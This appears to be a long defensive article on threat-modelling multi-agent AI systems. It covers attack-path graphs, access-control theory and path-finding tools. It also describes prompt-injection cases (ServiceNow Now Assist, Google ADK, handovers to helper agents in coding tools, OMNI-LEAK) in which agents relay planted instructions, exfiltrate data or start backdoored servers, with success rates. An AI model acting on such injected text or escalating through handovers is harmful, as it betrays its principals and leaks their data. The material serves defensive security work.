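The most exposed edge is the call from the mail agent to the finance agent, because the request both crosses a boundary and loses its author's name there. The call would still need a check even if it were proven to come from the mail agent. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a message with authenticated, delegated authority made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the underlying claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the model relied more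 on the message without getting better at judging it.

### An employee, an agent and its builder's credentials

SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, extended the tool to Microsoft's agents in July 2026. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes the model and the routes it can reveal. In the notation used here, three of them look like this:

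```
Employee  --may call-->                      agent  --acts as-->  builder  --has right-->  cloud resource
Anyone    --may call-->                      agent  --acts as-->  builder  --has right-->  cloud resource
Co-author --may edit the instructions of-->  agent  --acts as-->  builder  --has right-->  cloud resource
```

In the first route, an employee with few rights can use a Copilot Studio agent. The agent connects to other services with its builder's personal login, which has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When the employee makes a request, Azure checks the builder's permissions, not the employee's.

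Each of the three facts has an innocent explanation. The employee needs the agent, the builder chose the connection on purpose, and the builder needs Azure for other work. A reviewer who examined the settings one at a time could approve them all.

The second route starts with someone who has not signed in. An agent that requires no authentication accepts requests from anyone who has its link, and if it also uses its builder's credentials, a stranger can act through a verified employee's account. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". Public access may be deliberate, for example on a customer help page, but it is dangerous when combined with a privileged account. Different teams may review the two settings in different administrative tools, so neither sees the combination.

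A co-author has more control than either caller. Callers must persuade the agent, but a co-author can change its instructions and tools, and the agent will still use the builder's account.

Two other features of Microsoft's platform make the routes longer: workflows in Power Automate, its automation service, and agent blueprints. An agent can start a workflow that then starts another with its own stored connections, so authorisation may no longer depend on the original user. Semperis explains that agent identities in Entra have no passwords or certificates of their own and rely on their blueprint to obtain tokens. Whoever takes over a blueprint may therefore be able to act as every agent created from it, so the diagram needs an edge from the blueprint to each of those agents.

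### Edges that nobody can confirm

BloodHound's extension for agents draws an "acts as" edge only when it has confirmed that the agent does not use the caller's identity. It omits several other relationships, including shared connections and permission to run a workflow, because it cannot yet collect reliable evidence of them. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if each edge has a defensible meaning, and that size alone does not make a graph better.

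This makes good practical sense because a false edge can send a security team after a route that does not exist, and a team will stop trusting the tool after this happens several times. But a reader can easily assume that a missing edge means there is no route. In July, A2A links between agents in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform, were among the relationships whose support was still under development, so a company whose agents call each other there would get a graph without those calls.

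SpecterOps has made the opposite choice elsewhere. BloodHound draws an edge wherever an account has the right to log in to a computer remotely, even though a firewall may block the connection and its collector for Windows networks cannot read firewall rules. Robbins calls this an informed assumption, based on several years of experience in hundreds of networks. A BloodHound package for Microsoft SQL Server goes further and labels six kinds of edge "possible (not guaranteed)". According to pkg.go.dev's *bloodhound* (2026), the search for routes follows these edges by default, but a user can switch them off.

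Nobody has comparable experience with agents, so SpecterOps has reason to be more cautious about them in a product that many companies will use to rank their problems. A company drawing its own agents can be less cautious, because it can usually settle a doubtful edge by asking the administrator, and a false alarm wastes perhaps an hour. It should draw a doubtful edge as a dashed line, note which evidence is missing, and search for routes both with and without that edge. In the invented company, it is unclear who can edit the finance agent's instructions. Until someone reads the list of co-authors, the diagram should show dashed lines to the finance agent from everyone who administers the platform.

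A dashed line should mean only that the company does not know a setting. The company may be unsure whether the finance agent's model would obey a planted instruction, but the line from the shared folder is still solid because the agent certainly reads the folder.

### Data-flow diagrams and published methods

Many security teams already draw data-flow diagrams, which show processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. The teams then usually mark the trust boundaries and go through a checklist at each one, according to a post from the Cloud Security Alliance. The checklist is usually STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege).

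A company that has a data-flow diagram should start from it, because it is close to a provenance graph. The diagram would show the supplier's text on its way to the finance agent, but it normally wouldn't show which account each agent uses or who can change an agent's instructions. In a related recommendation, the software company SAS (2025) says that threat models for agents should represent goals and instructions in the same way as trust boundaries and data flows.

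The best-known method made for agents is MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance. Huang's complaint about STRIDE is that it does not explicitly consider what happens when several agents interact. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
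5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

The team lists threats in each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks them, and plans and monitors the countermeasures.

MAESTRO's layers are useful for finding dangers that an edge table omits, such as poisoned training data or tampering with the monitoring system. They are less suited to indirect access, because the mail agent and the finance agent both belong to the top layer and the route between them stays within it. However, in MAESTRO's first step the team defines each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions, and an edge table is a good way to record them.

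OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, applied its list of agent threats to multi-agent systems in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). Four months later, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identified gaps in the guide, including "unsafe delegation escalation". The guide's worked examples, which include an agent that handles expense claims, are templates, not evidence of how often such attacks occur. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, a summary for practitioners, describes them as plausible scenarios rather than real incidents.

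MAESTRO's companion page, *Quickstart*, promises a usable threat model in 30 minutes, with five for trust boundaries. Five minutes might be enough to notice the boundary between the mail agent and the finance agent, but it would not be enough to check which account each tool uses. Without that check, the Copilot Studio route stays hidden.

### When to redraw

An agent's reach can grow without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes a schema or lets an agent delegate to another. Schema changes are the least obvious of the three because they can leave the diagram's nodes and edges the same, as would happen if a developer changed the finance agent's input from an invoice number to free text.

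Changes to people's jobs also affect their agents. If an agent acts as its builder, it gains any new rights the same day the builder is promoted. When the builder leaves, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it. Microsoft found that common misconfigurations included these ownerless agents, as well as MCP tools that builders had copied between agents or left active after they were no longer needed.

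One administrative setting can change much of the diagram. When an administrator approves an inheritable permission for a blueprint in Microsoft Entra, all present and future agents from that blueprint can receive it. Administrators can also forbid the use of builders' credentials throughout a Copilot Studio environment, which removes every "acts as" edge to a builder within about a minute. Agents that run on a schedule then fail because nobody is there to sign in. Their owners will look for another way to connect them, and the company should check what they choose.

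A new agent that nobody has registered is the hardest change to catch. For registered agents, Surapani and colleagues propose an inventory that records which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which other agents it can create and who is accountable for it. They warn that burdensome registration drives people to build agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

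The Cloud Security Alliance's post recommends an automatic check each time developers build new software, because it says a written threat model goes out of date almost immediately. This check would catch a new tool in the code, but not a sharing setting that someone changed in an administrator's console. The company also needs to collect the settings on a schedule, perhaps every night, and compare the edges with the previous day's. A person should review any new edge that leads towards permission to change bank details or release payments.

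## Calculating which systems each agent can reach

Once a company has stored its diagram as data, a program can trace the routes through it. The program starts at one node, follows every open edge in the direction of influence, and records how it reached each new node.

```
reach(start, targets):
    path  = {start: [start]}
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        node = remove the first item from queue
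        for each open edge from node to next:
            if next is not in path:
                path[next] = path[node] + [next]
                add next to queue
    return every target in path, with its path
```

If the start is a person or an agent, the targets are the rights in the diagram. If it is a data store such as the ledger, the targets are the outsiders who might receive the data. "Open" edges are those the company has not marked as closed. The program also checks that a node is not already in `path`. Without this check it would loop, because the mail agent calls the finance agent and the finance agent replies.

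The stored path is a *witness*, the term Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* uses for a sequence of steps that proves a transfer is possible. A reviewer can check the path edge by edge without trusting the program that found it.

For each starting point, the program looks at each edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. The example has 15 nodes and 17 edges, but a diagram with thousands would still take very little time. The program keeps only one shortest path to each target, so after closing that path the company has to run the program again to check whether a longer one remains.

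### Results for the example company

| Start | Reaches | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Read the ledger; change bank details; release payments | Suppliers → invoice mailbox → mail agent → finance agent → finance agent's account → right |
| Mail agent | The same three rights | Mail agent → finance agent → finance agent's account → right |
| Report agent | The same three rights | Report agent → shared folder → finance agent → finance agent's account → right |
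| Ana | The same three rights | Ana → report agent → shared folder → finance agent → finance agent's account → right; for reading the ledger, Ana → right |
| Ben | The same three rights; approve changes and payments | Ben → report agent → shared folder → finance agent → finance agent's account → right; for approval, Ben → right |
| Finance agent | The same three rights | Finance agent → finance agent's account → right |
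| Ledger | Suppliers | Ledger → finance agent → mail agent → suppliers |

These results include the fifteen warnings from the arrangement-only bound. Ana already has permission to read the ledger, so only fourteen of those warnings are cases of indirect access.

The report agent, which may not call any other agent, reaches the bank details in four steps through the shared folder. The ledger's route out takes three steps and matters most in combination with the supplier's route in. A supplier who can make the finance agent read the ledger learns nothing from that alone, but the reply travels back through the mail agent, so the supplier can both ask and receive the answer by email.

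Ben's result shows a risk, even though the company trusts him with its payments. He has permission to approve changes, but through the report agent he could also cause one. He could then both start a payment and approve it. Companies usually give these two jobs to different people to prevent this.

In the table, only Ben reaches the right to approve. If the diagram were complete, this would be certain whatever the agents' models do, but the diagram leaves out the requests that Ben receives. When the company adds them, an edge will run from the finance agent to Ben, and a supplier will have a path to the approval right through a person who might believe a false request.

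### When agents can change the diagram

The calculation assumes that the edges stay the same while the agents work. In the example company they do, because only an administrator can add a caller or issue a credential. But on a platform where agents can start other agents or share connections with them, new routes may appear during the work. The company then needs to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give the mail agent a right over the accounts. Computer scientists call this the *safety question*.

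*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table called the access matrix. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has to that thing. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

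Another of their commands closely resembles the mail agent's situation. It lets one program read a file "indirectly" if that program has a special right over a second program that can read the file. The command adds the right to read to the first program's cell, then immediately deletes it. The table is the same before and after, so an auditor who compared the two versions would not notice that the program had briefly held the right.

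Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this type. They showed that the access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that a right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a particular state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given program will finish, which no algorithm can do.

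Despite this result, a company may still be able to prove that its own arrangement is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. If agents cannot create anything, the table has a finite number of possible states, so a program could in principle try them all.

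A broad class of realistic systems for which an algorithm always works is harder to find. The 1976 paper gives an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but describes these systems as "not terribly realistic". Creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations, as would starting a helper agent and giving it a token. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard the question is for this class. Banning deletion doesn't help much. Bishop reports that Harrison and Ruzzo showed the question stays undecidable when nobody can delete anything, even if each command checks only two conditions.

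The *take-grant model* has much more restricted rules, so it always gives an answer. It represents a system as a graph that users can change in four ways. A user with the "take" right over another party can acquire any right that party holds. A user with the "grant" right over another party can give it any right the user holds. Users can also create new nodes and remove rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that an algorithm can decide whether a right can spread to a given party in time proportional to the size of the graph. This holds even though users can create unlimited new nodes. The algorithm only has to look for chains of take and grant edges with certain shapes in the existing graph, so it does not need to try out sequences of steps.

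These edges are less one-directional than an administrator might expect. Suppose a supervisor agent can take a worker agent's rights, while the worker has no rights over the supervisor. If they cooperate, the worker can still obtain the supervisor's right to the ledger:

1. The worker creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The supervisor takes the grant right over the object from the worker.
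3. The supervisor grants the object its own right to the ledger.
4. The worker takes that right from the object.

Bishop shows that information can also pass between two users, in either direction, if one has the take or grant right over the other. An algorithm can find all such flows in linear time too. This matters even if agents do not conspire, because they tend to accept each other's requests.

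Whether a company can reliably calculate which systems each agent can reach depends on how its platform lets agents share access. If an agent can only pass on rights it holds and start helpers with those rights, the rules are close to take-grant, and a program can give a definite answer. If administrators can write their own rules, each with several conditions and effects, no method will work in every case.

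Bishop describes a class of systems for which an algorithm can answer the safety question. These systems limit creation in two ways that suit agents particularly well. A new party never has more rights than its creator, and different types of party cannot create each other in a circle. Under these limits, the mail agent could start a helper that summarises long emails, but the helper could not start another mail agent or receive a right that the mail agent lacks.

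The company could then draw the helper as part of the mail agent, but only if it also redraws every edge into the helper as an edge into the mail agent. A helper that accepts uploaded files from the public gives the public a new way to influence the agent that created it, even if the helper has no new rights.

### Weighting links by distance

The basic calculation gives every edge the same weight, so a link between two agents in the accounts department counts as much as one between the accounts and the public website. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to decide which links deserve attention. The company first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments below it, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two actions, a and b, is

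d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest scope that contains both resources. The root has depth 0, so two resources that share only the company get a factor of 1/2. Two resources in the same department get 1/8, and each further level divides the factor by four again. F is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' values. Labels accumulate down the tree, so a resource also inherits its department's sensitivity.

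Suppose the ledger has a multiplier of 1.75 and the payroll's multiplier is no higher. The ledger and the text of the public website meet only at the root, so their distance is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875. The ledger and the payroll are both in the finance department, so their distance is 0.125 × 1.75 = 0.219. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first pair.

The full method applies the threshold to links between agents. If one agent writes to a resource that another reads, the link runs from the writer to the reader. Its score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, the link runs both ways, and its score is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when tasks go in only one direction, because replies, files and tool outputs can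 carry influence back. A link stays in the graph if its score is at least the threshold, and a reachability calculation then finds everything each agent could do through the remaining links.

Parisel's own example uses a threshold of 0.21875, which would keep both of the pairs above. The 0.5 in that example is each agent's budget, the maximum distance allowed between any two actions that the agent can perform or bring about through others.

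A system satisfies "least autonomy" if every agent stays within its budget, the company has explicitly allowed every remaining link, and no group of agents forms one of three dangerous combinations. In one of these, an agent influences whoever decides on its access. For instance, an agent that is trying to get a document released writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. A budget check alone would not detect this, because both agents stay within their budgets.

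The distance depends only on where resources are in the tree and how sensitive they are, so it is not a measure of risk. It is the same whether an agent reads a record or deletes it. It also does not account for who wrote the content that passes along a link, whether a filter checks that content, or which stage a piece of work has reached. Position in the tree always outweighs sensitivity. The most sensitive pair within a department scores 0.25, while the least sensitive pair that meets only at the root scores 0.5.

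This could hide an attack route in the example company. If the company files everything that the mail agent and the finance agent use under the finance department, the link between them scores 0.219 with a multiplier of 1.75, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the supplier's route to the bank details from the graph. If the company files the invoice mailbox under customer service instead, the link scores 0.875 and the route stays in the graph, although the attack is the same.

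Parisel tests the theory only on an invented example and leaves calibrating the threshold and the budget to future work. For now, it would be safer to run the calculation on the whole diagram and use the distances only to sort the results, if at all.

### Three tools and their error rates

Researchers have built tools that find such paths in working software, and their results give some idea of how often a path on a graph is a real danger.

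*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, AgentFlow, that reads an agent program's source code without running it. A handover from one agent to another may be a single setting that an ordinary code analyser would not recognise as a call. AgentFlow therefore has definitions for 143 such constructs from five agent-building frameworks. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can enter the tool's inputs.

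Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 Python programs from GitHub and found risky paths in 238 of them, or 4.4 per cent. In 129 of these, a path led to a tool that sends data outside. Two of the researchers then read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a real path that ended at a tool they considered harmless. In 20 of those, the tool could only read files or a database, and in the other five it was a restricted calculator.

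Whether the 20 are false alarms depends on what a company wants to protect. The route that takes the ledger's contents to suppliers involves only reading, so a company worried about leaks might well want to know about such paths.

AgentFlow also misses risks. Among 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, the researchers found nine with a risk. AgentFlow missed most of these because developers had written their own wrappers or connected tools while the program was running. Agents without a report may greatly outnumber those with one, so at this rate AgentFlow could have missed more risks than it found.

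AgentFlow is also limited to analysing one program at a time, and it does not cover agents built with little or no code. If different teams at the example company had built the report agent and the finance agent as separate programs, neither program's code would show the whole route through the shared folder.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by attacking the agent. It starts with a similar graph, then adds known weaknesses and the agent's built-in defences. It looks for paths to dangerous operations, such as running a command, from places where an outsider can supply text. For each path, a language model writes an attack and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens then runs the conversation and checks whether the agent does something it should not.

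On five popular coding agents, the tool found 70 paths and confirmed 44 of them (about 63 per cent) as vulnerabilities, taking roughly 40 minutes per agent. Twelve now have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. In one of them, found in the coding agent Aider, an attacker's instructions in a project's README file influence the model that plans changes, which then passes its plan to the model that edits the code.

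Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, another open-source agent. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The same language model on its own found at most two in each of three attempts. On Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit, a tool that only reads code, found none that the researchers could confirm. Agent Audit's reports included dummy passwords in test files.

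*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, an older tool that uses logical rules to work out how an attacker could move through a computer network. An analyst lists facts, such as which agents receive outside input, which message each other directly, which share storage, and which language model each one uses. A rule might state that an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes input from users, has a model with a known weakness, and does not clean its input. Further rules specify when the attack can spread to the next agent.

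There is much less evidence for ATAG. Gandhi and colleagues applied it to a trip planner with three agents and an email assistant with five. In the email assistant, a planted message made the last agent search the victim's mailbox for confidential emails and send excerpts to the attacker. ATAG's graphs contained the attacks on both applications, but the researchers had written the rules with those attacks in mind. The result shows that the notation can describe such attacks, but not whether the tool would find one that nobody had thought of.

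| Tool | Tested on | Found | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 5,399 Python programs | Risky paths in 238 programs | 27 of 100 reports checked | Risks in 9 of 100 unreported agents checked |
| AgentLens | Five coding agents | 44 vulnerabilities from 70 paths | Reports only confirmed attacks | Unknown |
| AgentLens | 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw | 15 | None | 5 |
| ATAG | Two applications | The attacks the researchers had staged | Not measured | Not measured |

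### Why most lists of paths need ranking

AgentLens failed to confirm 26 of its 70 paths, even though its attacks took the agents' defences into account. A few of those paths may still be dangerous, since a longer conversation or a better attack might have worked. But many paths on a graph don't work in practice, because an edge shows only that a step is possible. The finance agent may read the shared folder only once a month, a filter may remove the planted sentence, or the model may ignore it.

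Each step in a chain can also be possible on its own even though the whole chain is not. For example, a message short enough to pass the mail agent's filter might be too short to persuade the finance agent. The calculation checks each edge separately, so it does not show whether a single message could get through all of them.

A company can't use one standard ratio to estimate vulnerabilities from the number of paths, because the ratio varies by agent. AgentLens found 12 paths in the coding agent Goose and confirmed 12 vulnerabilities. In Aider, it found 19 paths and confirmed eight vulnerabilities.

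Before ranking its paths, a company can shorten the list by removing every path that lies entirely within a longer one, as Lv and colleagues do. In the example company, the mail agent's three paths are the last parts of the supplier's paths, and the report agent's three are the last parts of Ben's. Removing them reduces the fourteen cases of indirect access to eight: three for suppliers, two for Ana and three for Ben.

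Lv and colleagues then give each path a priority of 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length, where severity and length are fractions of the highest values on the list. Length lowers the priority because more has to go right for the attacker on a longer path. The most severe path gets 0.4 if it is also the longest, while a path half as severe and a fifth as long gets 0.29. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they had enough time to test every path regardless of its priority.

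ATAG estimates an attack's chance of success by multiplying each step's success rate from published experiments. Three steps that each work 64 per cent of the time give about 26 per cent. This assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful when the agents share a model. Every agent in both of Gandhi and colleagues' applications used GPT-4o mini. Text that deceives one copy of a model has a good chance of deceiving another, so the real figure could be much higher.

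Another approach is to count the users who must act before information can pass between two points, as Bishop (1996) does in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. In an earlier paper on theft, Bishop also considers whether the owner of the information has to be one of them. In that paper's example, Alice has a key to a vault of secret documents and locks it in her desk when she leaves. Bobby, the head of building security, can open the desk and copy the key without her cooperation. Cathy can read a document only if Alice takes it out and reads it where Cathy can see.

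The difference between Bobby and Cathy is useful for analysing agents. Someone with a copy of the finance agent's token can change a bank account regardless of what the finance agent's model would have output, so that path should rank first. The supplier's path is less certain because it works only if both the mail agent and the finance agent act on the request, but a supplier can keep trying with almost no effort.

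For the example company, it makes sense to rank paths first by who can start them and then by the damage at the end. Suppliers come first because the company has not verified who they are and anyone can write to the mailbox. Their path to the bank details ranks above their path to payments, since a changed account number redirects every later payment meant for that supplier, while the finance agent can release at most 10,000 euros at a time. Their path to reading the ledger comes next, together with the route for sending its contents out by email. Ana's and Ben's paths rank lower because the company knows who they are, provided the report agent records who asked for each report. All eight paths enter the finance agent through either the mail agent's call or the shared folder.

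## How outside text crosses from one agent to another

The supplier can reach the bank details through the agents only if the mail agent turns the email into a request and the finance agent carries it out. The finance agent is more likely to do so because the request comes from the mail agent, which it trusts, rather than from the stranger who wrote the email.

### A request without its author

A model receives its input in labelled parts. The developer's instructions have a system label, a person's requests have a user label, and anything a tool returns, such as an email or a file, has a tool label. Developers train models to obey system and user text and to treat tool text as information. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, describe how a handover between agents can give text a higher label than it started with. In the invented company, it could happen like this:

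1. The mail agent fetches the supplier's email. Its software labels the text as a tool result, so the model has some reason to distrust instructions in it.
2. The model treats the new account number as ordinary business and writes a request to the finance agent to update Supplier 114.
3. The finance agent's software opens a new conversation and puts the request where a person's request would normally go, with a user label.
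4. The finance agent's model receives a short, reasonable request from a user, and calls the accounts system with the agent's own credential.

A finance agent that followed the labels perfectly would still comply, because the label is wrong. He and colleagues demonstrated this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. When a project file asked the agent to start a server with a visible back door, it refused. But when the agent passed the task to a helper running the same model, the helper started the server. Codex can also use a model to review risky actions before they run. The reviewer rated this action high risk but approved it on the mistaken grounds that the user had explicitly asked for it.

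He and colleagues then tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six coding tools running 2026 models. Conventional injections that stayed in a file achieved none of the goals in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven in Gemini CLI. With a handover, the attacks achieved all 13 in all six tools. The average success rate of 97.3 per cent excludes attempts that failed at the handover, because it covers only text that had already gained the higher label.

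These were coding tools that start their own helpers, and a company could set up its finance agent differently. The company could label every request from another agent as a tool result, but a well-trained model might then ignore the mail agent's legitimate questions too, because one label cannot show both that the mail agent may ask about invoices and that a stranger supplied the account number.

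*Conflux* (2026) suggests a stricter test, under which an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it. The change of bank details fails this test because the supplier influenced it without having permission for it. A harmless question about an invoice also fails, as it does under Siu and colleagues' condition, unless the company has recorded a permission for it. To apply the test, software needs a provenance graph that covers every handover. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats detecting risky content and checking authority as separate jobs, so a filter for suspicious content can't replace the test.

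### ServiceNow: a ticket that recruited a second agent

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described a weakness in Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of agents. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorised support tickets and one that could read, create and change records. Costello then used an account with few rights to file a ticket containing planted instructions.

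When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it called the second agent. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records outside the company.

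Nobody had deliberately connected the two agents. When an administrator publishes agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow puts them in one team and makes them discoverable by default. If an agent cannot finish a task, a background component looks for another agent in the team that can. On a diagram, each new agent in the channel would add "may call" edges to and from all the others.

The boundary between the ticket's author and the administrator's session failed. The agents ran with the rights of the user who had started them, in this case an honest administrator, and the attacker's text reached them through the ticket. ServiceNow's access rules correctly stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket and let the administrator's agents open it.

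ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. That answer is defensible because customers can change all the settings involved, but AppOmni believes most administrators do not know that the background components exist. AppOmni benefits if customers worry about these agents, because it sells a product that monitors them, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

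AppOmni recommends supervised execution for powerful tools and separate teams for agents with different tasks. Separate teams would have kept Costello's two agents apart. They would not help the invented company much, because its mail agent can't answer suppliers' questions without the finance agent.

### Google's ADK repository: a command from a trusted account

Google develops its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository where anyone can propose a change. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes two kinds of agents that worked in the repository. A public-facing agent sorted incoming proposals and commented on them. More powerful agents reviewed code and carried out other commands, but only when a trusted account, such as a maintainer's, posted the command in a comment.

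The public-facing agent posted comments through a user account with collaborator status, which the other agents trusted. An outsider who could get a command into one of those comments could therefore start an agent meant only for maintainers. The software correctly identified the account that posted the command but did not check where the command came from.

The comment thread connected the two agents even though they never called each other. The shared folder connects the report agent and the finance agent in much the same way. An edge table would have shown the route from outsiders through the proposal, the sorting agent and the comment thread to the maintainers' agent.

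Lisichkin tested the attack on a copy of the setup and gained access to a token that could edit comments, submit reviews and change labels, but could not change the code. An attacker could have made it look as if a colleague had asked for a review and the automated reviewer had approved the proposed change, but a maintainer would still have had to merge it.

Google's reward panel declined to pay, saying it does not reward reports in which an attacker must also deceive a person to compromise the software. It did credit Lisichkin, and Google had hardened the repository by 9 July 2026, five weeks after the report.

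Meanwhile the repository had gained another pair of agents with the same flaw. One used a trusted account to analyse whatever outsiders posted, and the other wrote code to fix a problem when instructed from that account. The stakes were higher this time because the code-writing agent ran with the account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin could not establish whether the token allowed direct changes to the main code. The affected workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. Google rated the impact as reduced because code had to pass a further internal review before reaching its own codebase.

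Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a real production system. The flaw was in a live repository, but Lisichkin reports no completed attack by anyone else. AppOmni had also shown one agent recruiting another in a commercial product nine months earlier. The merge is more relevant to the invented company, because the deceived agents needed a person to merge the code, whereas the company's finance agent can change a bank account without anyone else's agreement.

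### Checks outside the model

Software can also be placed between a deceived agent and the action. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this on a chain in which a Researcher gathers documents, a Validator approves or rejects a task, and an Executor carries it out on a database. The Researcher and the Validator used Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. Each condition consisted of 180 trials, with 60 tasks (24 of them unsafe) run three times each.

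One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe task went ahead, but none did when the Executor required a signed token for the task and also looked up the action in a separate policy.

The experiment shows that a correct policy, enforced outside the model, still works after an agent earlier in the chain has failed. Neither figure measures how easily a model is deceived. The forging routine never called a model, so the 100 per cent was built into the test. In the main version, the policy contained the correct answer for each task. A second policy, which listed the data each action could touch, worked equally well, but the same researchers wrote it.

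Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the signing key and tested each check separately, with 60 trials per condition. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, while the token alone stopped none. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the request, but the action may still be forbidden.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents in 14 ways, with 50 texts for each. Instructions hidden in messages between agents succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts. Signing every message and attaching a record of its contributors reduced this to 2.8 per cent. The tests used three models from 2024, and each percentage is the highest among the three.

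Paul and Nandy explain that injected text cannot forge a valid signature, which would stop an outsider from impersonating the mail agent. But if a supplier's email deceives the real mail agent, the agent will sign the request itself and the signature will be valid. The record of contributors could still help if it names the supplier and the finance agent's software acts on it. The experiment did not test the signature and the record separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role left the 31 per cent unchanged, probably because the receiving agent can still misuse those tools.

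Safin and colleagues also put a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It never caused the Validator to approve an unsafe task, even when the other checks were off, but it did cause the Validator to reject 49 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model call to remove false claims of approval reduced these rejections to 7 per cent. The Validator then approved about 4 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped all of them. The false approval was conspicuous, so a subtler one might have worked better. An attacker might also be satisfied with the rejections, since they prevent a finance agent from carrying out genuine requests.

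### When a weaker agent does the reading

Companies often use a cheaper model to read large amounts of material and a stronger one to decide what to do. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a broadly similar system, in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, could call a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table through the agents.

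The attacker planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, the database agent read the text, fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator to have them emailed out. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address. They ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, and in half of them the attack used knowledge of the database's layout. The results table gives the average number of questions per leak, as a range across three sizes of database.

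| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 trials | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4's result depended on the agents around it. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, data leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text, so the orchestrator didn't see the wording that would have revealed the attack. With the roles swapped, data leaked at most once in every 84 questions, and not at all in most conditions. Claude also failed occasionally when the attack involved copying the data into the public table instead of emailing it.

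Naik and colleagues calculate that even at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day and that every question brings up the planted text. They tested no defences, and all five models date from 2025.

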